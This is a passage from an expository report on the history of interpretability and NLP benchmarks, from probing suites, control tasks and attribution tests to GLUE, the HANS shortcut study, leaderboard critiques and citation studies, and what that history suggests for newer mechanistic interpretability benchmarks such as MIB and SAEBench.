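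The field was also growing quickly. Wiblin wrote in his introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda that it had gone from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. More researchers would have produced more methods and collaborations even without new benchmarks.

### Convenience as a cause of clustering

If papers concentrate on a few models, the reason may be that researchers prefer models that are easy to run and already have tools and SAEs. The available counts give this explanation considerable support. Benchmarks are another plausible cause, because they specify which models to use.

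The most detailed count, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), covers 337 papers on what transformers know about syntax, published up to July 2025. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. Only 42 of the papers used a benchmark, so benchmarks are unlikely to be the main cause of this focus on BERT. Graichen and colleagues point to BERT's early availability, good performance and suitability for many questions.

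Convenience also seems to affect the choice of topic. Most papers studied English and grammatical features that existing software can easily detect, such as parts of speech. Methods varied much more. Graichen and colleagues found more than 80 in the 140 papers they classed as mechanistic, so a field that concentrates on a few models can still use many methods. Benchmarks had some influence among the 42 papers that used them, since 29 chose the same one.

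Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest model in each of 184 papers on the internals of open transformers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, even though much better open models were available by then. In 2019–2020, the median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The gap opened before MIB existed, so MIB can't have caused it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected engineering barriers, which their own service aims to remove, but some researchers may have preferred small models because they are cheaper and simpler.

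*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about models from two years of papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the 2025 papers, the most popular language models were the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. The catalogue covers more than interpretability, and many of its findings concern closed GPT models, whose internals TransformerLens and nnsight can't access. General popularity must therefore explain part of the clustering.

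There is also more direct evidence that tools shape the choice of model. Larson reports that requests kept accumulating for models that TransformerLens did not support. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) tested whether an earlier finding held more widely, using three models that were all available through TransformerLens. The first public circuit-tracing software supported Gemma-2-2B, for which Gemma Scope already had transcoders. MIB likewise used existing public SAEs, which limited where it could test them. In such cases the tools influence the benchmark, and anyone who later counts which models are used could easily mistake the tools' effect for the benchmark's.

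Researchers who study less common kinds of model may have to rebuild basic tools. A reward model outputs one score instead of probabilities for the next word, but some of TransformerLens's basic functions assume an output vocabulary. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library that rebuilds those functions for reward models. A researcher with only a few months might reasonably choose an ordinary language model instead.

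Version 3 of TransformerLens added thousands of models in April 2026, a year after MIB had chosen its own, which makes it possible to test the two explanations. If missing tools were the main constraint, later papers should use a wider range of models of similar size, including ones outside MIB. If researchers chose models mainly for the benchmarks, most later papers should still use MIB's. The three counts can't yet show which happened because they cover papers from before the release.

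## Probing suites: an earlier attempt at standard tests

Interpretability had standard tests well before the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). In 2018, two years before *Zoom In* argued for studying circuits, language processing researchers released shared tasks, data and code for studying what networks represent. By 2020 they had learned that a high score on these tests can mean very little.

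### SentEval and the ten probing tasks

At the time, many researchers wanted a general-purpose sentence embedding, a single list of numbers that represents a whole sentence. Each group tested encoders, the networks that produce these embeddings, with its own code and settings, often on datasets so small that minor differences could change the outcome. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) put tasks that most papers already used into one toolkit, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. It feeds the embeddings to a simple classifier with recommended settings, so that scores from different papers are comparable. On film reviews, averaging ready-made word vectors scored 77.4%, a trained encoder scored 81.1%, and the best system built for that one task scored 83.1%.

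The toolkit spread quickly. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (2018) used it within two months of the SentEval paper. *DefSent* (2021) described it as popular, and *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (2022) rebuilt it for Spanish.

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced ten probing tasks, each about one simple property of a sentence. They did so because a good score on classifying film reviews doesn't reveal what an embedding contains. They trained a probe for each task on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000 others. They also blocked some shortcuts. In the tense task, for example, the verbs that determined the answer differed between training and test sentences, so a probe could not just memorise a list of past-tense verbs.

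These are the accuracies, in per cent, for one encoder design before and after it learned to translate English into French:

| Task | What the probe must work out | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length ranges applies | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words is present | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
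| Tree depth | How deeply nested the grammar is | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | The sequence of main phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Swapped words | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense | Past or present | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number | Singular or plural | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
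| Odd word out | Whether someone has replaced a word | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Swapped clauses | Whether two clauses have changed places | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

Conneau and colleagues compared three encoder designs and seven kinds of training. They concluded that encoders capture a wide range of linguistic properties, well beyond what simple baselines capture. Encoders trained on translation did better on the probing tasks than encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but worse on SentEval's practical tasks. Of the probing tasks, word content was the most closely tied to the practical tasks, since its scores correlated positively with scores on all of them. Encoders could apparently do fairly well on SentEval just by preserving which words a sentence contains.

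Several scores were suspicious because they exceeded the ceiling, which for the grammatical tasks is the share of labels that a linguist judged correct in a small sample. An automatic parser had supplied those labels, so a probe can exceed the ceiling by reproducing the parser's mistakes. An encoder trained on the same parser's output scored 95.1% on subject number, which Conneau and colleagues attributed to this effect.

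The untrained encoder, whose weights were random, matched the trained one on tense and on the odd word out. It received ready-made word vectors, which explains its success on tense. Its success on the odd word out is harder to explain, because those vectors alone did little better than guessing. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the network's design must already suit the task.

### Control tasks and selectivity

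Another possibility is that the probe itself learned the task. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. It could learn grammar from the word identities alone, even if the network had learned none.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always have tag 12. The network can't have learned these tags from language, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

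They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose the probe with 1,000 hidden units, though it learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones. In the task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

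Selectivity also changed conclusions about the network. Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for tagging, and the linear probe gave the same ranking, with 97.2% accuracy against 96.6%. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and only 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer were relying on word identity, which is easier to read there. With the larger probe, an untrained network scored 97.1%, just above the second layer's 97.0%. But selectivity was 8.8 for the second layer and 1.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that training had taught that layer something about parts of speech, even though accuracy showed no gain.

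Control tasks also drew criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need baselines but objected that random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, which makes memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control task gave a misleading result. A new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had shown the probe to be the best at avoiding the problem that control tasks are meant to detect.

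### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs as well as how often it is right. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the correct tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible:

1. She sends the first few tags without compression. With 45 possible tags, each takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
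2. Both train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A tag to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so it costs 1 bit if *p* is 1/2 and 3 bits if *p* is 1/8.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the tags.

If the activations make the tags obvious, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is small. If the probe has to memorise the tags, it needs many examples, and its poor early predictions increase the total.

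On ELMo's first layer, a probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The gap in accuracy was modest, but the random tags took about five times as many kilobits to send (515, compared with 96 for the real tags). The result held when Voita and Titov changed the size of the probe, so there was no need to search for a selective probe, one that does well on real tags but poorly on random ones.

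However, description length ranked ELMo's layers differently from selectivity. Encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits with the first layer and 115 with the second, which favours the first. Description length reflects how easily a probe can extract the tags, while selectivity compares the probe's success on those tags with its ability to memorise. Researchers still had to decide which measure mattered for their claim.

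Neither measure shows that the network uses the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, cites work from 2021 showing that probes detect what a network encodes rather than what it uses. Amnesic probing, one response to this problem, removes a property from the activations and checks whether the network's behaviour changes.

### ERASER, ROAR and OpenXAI

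Another group of researchers studied input attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. They built standard tests of their own:

- **ROAR (2019)** deletes the pixels that a method ranks as most important, retrains the network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.
- **ERASER (2020)** combines seven language datasets in which people marked the words that justify each answer. It checks whether a method picks the same words, and whether the model's prediction survives when it sees only the words the method picked.
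- **OpenXAI (2022)** added synthetic data, a large set of metrics and public leaderboards.

These tests did not settle which attribution methods to trust. ROAR's retrained network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored, much as a strong probe can learn a task by itself. In ERASER, the reasons people give for an answer may differ from what the model relied on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites evidence that someone can manipulate attributions without changing the model's predictions, and a proof that no attribution method can meet several intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

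Later mechanistic benchmarks such as MIB score a model's internal parts instead of its inputs, but they still use part of the older approach. MIB's faithfulness test, for example, does with a model's parts roughly what ERASER does with words.

### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

Interventions were meant to avoid the weakness of probes, but distributed alignment search (DAS) has to learn which directions to swap, which it does by rotating the activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if DAS can also transform that space nonlinearly.

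They proved that a flexible enough map can align almost any algorithm with almost any network. The proof assumes that the activations at every layer identify the input, that changing the activations at any layer can produce every possible output, and that the network solves the task and has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps. Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set new activations that produce that answer. A perfect alignment found with such a map is therefore no evidence of how the network works.

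Unlike the proof, the experiments included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the familiar sentences about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first records the order of the names. Of the Pythia models they tested, only the larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned to complete such sentences. Yet a non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. On a simpler task, alignment with a small untrained network reached over 80%.

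Two findings make this problem less serious. Linear maps, which standard DAS uses, followed the 410-million-parameter model's real ability much more closely during training, although they sometimes scored higher than the model. And the non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, and MIB's private test set includes it, but it may not be enough for every task. The non-linear featurizers that beat DAS in the 2025 shared task would be more convincing if they failed on an untrained model.

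Sutter and colleagues say their result revives the argument over probes, which they consider unresolved. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. In other cases, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, as they did with probes. *CausalGym*, a 2024 benchmark, had already borrowed Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for this kind of analysis.

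### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In January 2025 a similar problem emerged with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained some SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and others on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the features with a form of automated interpretability in which a language model uses its description of a feature to judge whether the highlighted words in a text activated it.

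In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. As a further control, the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. So the test can detect a complete lack of structure, but it can't reliably show whether structure came from training or was already in the text. For instance, a random network still responds consistently to the word "cat", and an SAE feature for that word is easy to describe.

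Features from random and trained models did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In random models, features tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues stressed that SAEs may well find meaningful features in trained models, and that their result is a criticism of the scores. They changed the paper's title to reflect this, but other papers cite it by its earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

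This kind of score had seemed more reliable in 2023, when Anthropic researchers found that it could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. SAEBench's version of the score did well on repeatability in Chanin's audit, but a repeatable test can still give high scores to features that don't come from training.

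### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against alternatives.

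Its simplest proposal is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies and *r* of them score at least as well as the real network, then

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

Suppose 3 of 100 random copies match the real network. Then *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even 20 copies are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches the real network.

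The paper tries this on three probing tasks. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the location of places, the final layers of a Pythia model clearly beat copies that kept the trained word vectors but had random layers after them. A failure means that the probe found no sign that training had added to the information in a layer. The layer may still contain that information, since much of it may already be present in the word vectors.

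Random copies can't help when several explanations fit equally well. In the paper's example, two parts of a tiny network, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does one with only B, so preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie. An extra experiment breaks the tie by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The network's output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both parts passes this test and the equivalent one for B. When the available experiments can't break a tie, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

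Under these rules, researchers could still choose a task that favours their own method, but they would have to declare the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. It does not exempt benchmarks of practical usefulness, which can also produce false findings if they lack a random comparison or a measure of uncertainty.

### What this history predicts

Standard scores spread quickly, and adequate controls come later. SentEval was in use within months, while control tasks appeared 16 months after the ten probing tasks. Conneau and colleagues already had the idea of a control and included untrained encoders in their results, but researchers took longer to accept that such results undermined the scores.

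If newer benchmarks follow the same course, people will cite MIB and SAEBench scores for some time before they routinely run the same methods on random networks. BlackboxNLP introduced a reproducibility track in 2026, which suggests that this correction has begun. But this forecast is weak because it relies on a few episodes in neighbouring areas, and researchers who remember the argument over probes may move faster.

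A good control can stay in use, as control tasks have. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still presented them as a baseline for probes. That month *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted them to probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early activations, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it.

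Shared tests also made the faults easier to find and fix. Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's data, probes and code, so anyone could compare description length directly with selectivity. If each group had still used its own tasks, it would have learned much less about its own scores from a flaw in another group's.

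## GLUE and what citation studies show about benchmarks

SentEval could test only networks that turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a test suite open to any language system. It is a good case for studying how a leaderboard affects a field, because researchers came to treat its score as a general marker of progress and its history is well documented.

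### Nine tasks and one average

GLUE has nine English tasks, all built on existing datasets. A system has to judge, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. The largest training set has 393,000 examples and the smallest has 634. GLUE includes small training sets to give an advantage to systems that use knowledge from other tasks, rather than learning each task from scratch. Entrants uploaded their systems' predictions to a website, which ranked the systems by average score.

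Every task counts equally in the GLUE average, whatever its size. The smallest task, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, has 146 test examples, so one more correct answer there adds about 0.08 points to the GLUE score. The largest task has 391,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and a system would need roughly 2,700 more correct answers there to gain as much. For a long time, many entrants didn't attempt the pronoun puzzles and gave the most common answer every time, which is right in 65% of cases.

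Scores rose quickly once researchers began to pretrain large models on unlabelled text before training them on the tasks:

| System | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best baseline with no pretraining beyond single words | 63.7 |
| System based on ELMo | 66.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT | 72.8 |
| Google's BERT | 80.2 |
| Non-expert humans (estimate) | 87.1 |
| Best system in early July 2019 | 88.4 |

Models' average score on GLUE passed the estimated human score within fifteen months of the benchmark's release, although they beat humans on only four of the nine tasks. They were much further behind on GLUE's diagnostic set, which doesn't count towards the average. It contains sentence pairs that experts wrote to test things like negation. On a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1, models scored 0.42 and human experts 0.80.

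Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE*, a harder replacement for GLUE, in May 2019. They collected about 30 task proposals, discarded those that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without long training, and ended up with eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. They estimated human performance at 89.8, and their best baseline scored 71.5. They expected closing the gap to require substantive innovations in several areas of machine learning. Twenty months later, in January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human estimate with a score of 90.3.

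The SuperGLUE paper attributed the earlier gains on GLUE to larger models, more computing power, more data and better designs. GLUE gave the developers of GPT and BERT a convincing way to show that pretraining worked, but they would probably have pursued pretraining without it.

### High scores from shortcuts

Even before models passed the human estimate on GLUE, there was evidence that some of their scores were misleading. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied MNLI, the GLUE task with the largest training set. In MNLI a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They suspected that models used three shortcuts:

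| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if it is... | First sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

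The training data encourages these shortcuts. The word-matching shortcut gives the right answer on 2,158 training pairs and the wrong answer on 261, so a model that relies on it is right on 89% of the pairs where it applies.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), with 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, but on HANS, BERT and three older models almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. On the half where it doesn't follow, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had changed places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowdworkers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on both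 halves.

The researchers then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT's score on MNLI, the standard test, only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, so it barely distinguished a model with a serious fault from a largely repaired one. BERT still failed on some kinds of sentence that the researchers had left out of the extra training.

### The common task method

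Leaderboards of this kind come from speech recognition. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes early AI researchers as split into rival camps with no agreed way to test their ideas. John McCarthy thought intelligence was logical reasoning, while Marvin Minsky thought it emerged from many interacting modules. Funders had little evidence for judging projects. One history of a 1980s programme describes managers at DARPA, the US defence research agency, judging them partly by how nervous the presenters seemed.

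Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a contest in which every team's system would transcribe the same unseen recordings. The team with the most words right would get the grant, but all the teams would have to share their methods. This approach became known as the common task framework.

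Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 between a Carnegie Mellon University system based on hand-written rules and a statistical model from the company BBN. Many linguists had dismissed the statistical model as "dumb engineering", but it narrowly won, and it won easily the next year, when five more teams competed. The contests scored systems by the share of words they got correct, a crude measure that ignored meaning and grammar but settled an argument that years of debate had not. DARPA used the same approach for machine translation and information retrieval, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits the agency's authority and money with making it the norm in AI.

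The method has practical advantages that even its critics accept. Comparing two systems takes little work because nobody has to rebuild a rival's system to measure it. A result on unseen data is credible even to people who don't trust or understand the system that produced it. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) adds that shared data makes it cheaper to enter a field, because a rich institution can pay for labels that everyone else then uses.

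A shared test can also persuade researchers to take an unpopular idea seriously. In 2012, when many researchers had given up on neural networks, the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs by more than ten percentage points. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks neural networks might otherwise have taken many more years to gain acceptance, because they carried a stigma that only a striking result on a familiar test could overcome.

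### Objections to leaderboards

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected to the word "general" in GLUE's name. GLUE and SuperGLUE can show how well a system does a handful of English tasks, but their creators presented success on those tasks as progress towards language understanding as a whole.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in 2020 that a leaderboard leaves out much of what users care about. A system that is 0.1 points more accurate than another but costs ten times as much to run ranks higher, though most users would choose the other. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, cites their work for the point that leaderboards neglect energy use and fairness.

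The same paper cites the "benchmark lottery", a 2021 argument that the best method often depends on which tests the organisers choose. Suppose system A scores 90, 70 and 80 on three tasks, and system B scores 80, 78 and 79. A wins with an average of 80 to B's 79. Without the first task, B would have won with 78.5 to A's 75.

Samuel Bowman, who helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE, wrote a critique with George Dahl in 2021 arguing that most benchmarks for language understanding no longer worked, because unreliable systems scored so highly that there was little room to show improvement. They wanted to repair benchmarks rather than abandon them, and asked for tests that require the skill in question, reliable labels, enough examples to detect small differences, and some way to discourage socially biased systems.

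Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) replies most directly to the critics. Hardt accepts the case against benchmarks, including the ethical objections to how companies obtain data and labels, and adds a statistical objection of his own. Textbooks say to lock test data away because people who see their scores can tune their systems to that data, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet. By that reasoning, he writes, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". His evidence is the deep learning revolution, which he regards as inseparable from ImageNet. This evidence is strong against the claim that benchmarks only produce an illusion of progress, but weaker against the worry about neglected alternatives, because nobody knows what those would have produced with the same effort.

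### Measuring what a benchmark measures

Researchers can now check some of these complaints question by question. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, adapts a technique that psychologists use to analyse exams. It starts with a record of which models got which questions right. From this it estimates how strong each model is on a few underlying abilities, how hard each question is, and how much each question depends on each ability. With two abilities, a standard formula for the chance of a correct answer is

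P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each, and b is the question's difficulty. For example, a question from a safety test might have a₁ = 0.2 for safety, a₂ = 1.5 for reasoning, and b = 0. A model with a safety level of 1 and a reasoning level of 0 has a 55% chance of getting it right. A model with those levels reversed has an 82% chance, so it gets a better safety score despite being less safe.

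Ai2 analyzed the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Without using the benchmarks' labels, the analysis found two main abilities, which corresponded to safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks matched their labels. But scores on BBQ, a social bias test usually counted as a safety benchmark, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. So did scores on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge. WMDP counts refusal or ignorance as the right response, so models that reasoned better scored worse.

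Such results show that a low score can have several causes, which is a problem for anyone who uses a single average to decide what to work on next. Ai2 stresses that these results don't make a benchmark flawed.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Counting how often papers use each dataset can partly show whether benchmarks narrow a field. Koch and colleagues did this using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, from 2015 to 2020.

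They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers use them 24, 10, 4 and 2 times. The datasets average 10 uses, and the average gap between two of them is 12. Dividing 12 by twice 10 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020.

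After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the five years. This is a modest increase, roughly equivalent in the example to a change from 20, 12, 5 and 3 uses to 24, 10, 4 and 2. More strikingly, just twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses. Shared data may make it easier to enter a field, but it also lets a few wealthy organisations decide what the field works on.

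Researchers often used datasets that other communities had made for other purposes. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their systems on datasets made for that task. Language research communities created more of their own datasets and borrowed fewer, and concentration increased less there. In some versions of the analysis, the trend for language tasks went in a different direction. The evidence for narrowing is therefore weakest in language research, the field that produced GLUE and the one closest to interpretability.

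The study is also limited because it counts datasets, and a field can try many methods on one dataset. Koch and colleagues say that some concentration is healthy, since a benchmark is useful only if enough people use it.

### The decline of rival methods

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including DARPA managers, company researchers and critics of deep learning, and searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches. The number of papers on neural networks began rising rapidly in 2013. The number on the main alternatives, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed about the same while the field grew rapidly, so these approaches lost most of their share even though researchers kept working on them.

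The paper partly blames benchmarking. If researchers need the best accuracy to get published, their safest choice is to make a small improvement to the current best model. The paper calls the result a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves little variety. Explainability was among the qualities that researchers neglected. The paper also argues that the approach worked, and that AI research made its fastest progress after researchers gave up much of their freedom to choose their own goals.

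Their own timeline complicates the argument, because benchmarks spread from 1987 and several families of methods competed on fairly equal terms for about 25 years afterwards. Accuracy mattered most in those years, but reviewers and theorists also cared about other things. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, so a method that needed little data could stand out. Tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these plots.

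Around 2012, researchers became able to train neural networks on graphics cards and very large datasets, which other methods could not use as well. Google, Facebook and other companies then invested heavily. Benchmarks made the advantage of neural networks obvious and rewarded researchers for adopting them, but benchmarks had not produced a monoculture by themselves.

### What such counts can show about cause

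Both studies are observational, so they don't show what would have happened if benchmarks had not spread. Koch and colleagues could adjust for the size and age of a task, but they had no group of similar tasks without benchmarks. Koch and Peterson studied a single history in which computing power, data, company money and benchmarks all became more important at the same time.

Benchmarks and deep learning may also have influenced each other. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes a "symbiosis" between them. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which deep learning was best at providing. Because the networks were hard to understand, reviewers relied more on benchmark scores to judge them.

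Evidence from other sciences is inconclusive. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015 deep learning and AI have grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad areas of research, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or fallen behind. Leaderboards play a much smaller part in most of those areas, which suggests a powerful method can displace older ones without leaderboards. But Koch and Peterson expect sciences that adopt deep learning to adopt its habits of evaluation too, so their account could also explain the trend.

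A better study would compare areas that adopted benchmarks at different times. Suppose the share of circuits papers that use MIB's four tasks rises from 30% to 50% after the benchmark's release. Over the same period, in a similar area without a benchmark, the share of papers that use the four most popular tasks rises from 30% to 45%. Then only 5 of the 20 points are evidence that MIB had an effect, and only if the two areas would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Simple counts can still rule out a cause. For example, they showed that researchers began relying on small models before MIB, so MIB can't have started that reliance.

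### How others cite interpretability papers

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) asked whether interpretability research affects the rest of natural language processing. They collected every paper from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers that cited them or were cited by them, for a total of 185,384. They also surveyed 138 people, most of whom did not work on interpretability. They defined interpretability research broadly, to include any work whose main aim is a deeper understanding of language systems.

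Interpretability papers were well cited, mostly by papers on other subjects. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation. Other researchers cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results.

We would expect that pattern in a field without shared tests, since there were few results to compare. It also shows that interpretability could influence people without such tests. Some of the most influential papers introduced new ways of thinking about a model, such as treating its blocks of neurons as a memory that stores and looks up facts. Leaderboards don't measure that kind of contribution. Among papers on other subjects that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed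 new methods.

Mosbach and colleagues found that 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper. They concluded that interpretability findings probably did not drive the most influential work. In their survey, 10% of those who said what the field lacked mentioned that researchers did not agree on which methods to trust, so nobody knew how to evaluate the results. The team called for standard, robust methods, although some respondents said that understanding models is worthwhile for its own sake.

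The study's data mostly describe the older of the two interpretability communities. The starting set leaves out the big machine learning conferences and the forums and company blogs where much early mechanistic work appeared. It also ends before MIB and SAEBench were released. If those benchmarks have changed how people work, a repeat of the study should find more citations that compare results.

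### GLUE and interpretability benchmarks compared

| | GLUE and SuperGLUE | Interpretability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisers score | A system's answers | A method's explanation of another model, or what an investigator finds with its help |
| Whether they know the truth | Mostly, from human labels | Only where someone planted the mechanism; otherwise they use a substitute such as faithfulness |
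| Who takes part | OpenAI, Google and academic groups | A few small teams (four in the 2025 MIB competition) |
| Commercial stakes | High, because companies build products on the same models | Low so far |
| How fast scores reach the limit | Models passed the human estimates in under 15 months and in 20 months | Varies widely: strong methods were almost perfect on some IOI tests from the start, while none did well on the carry variable in Gemma-2 |

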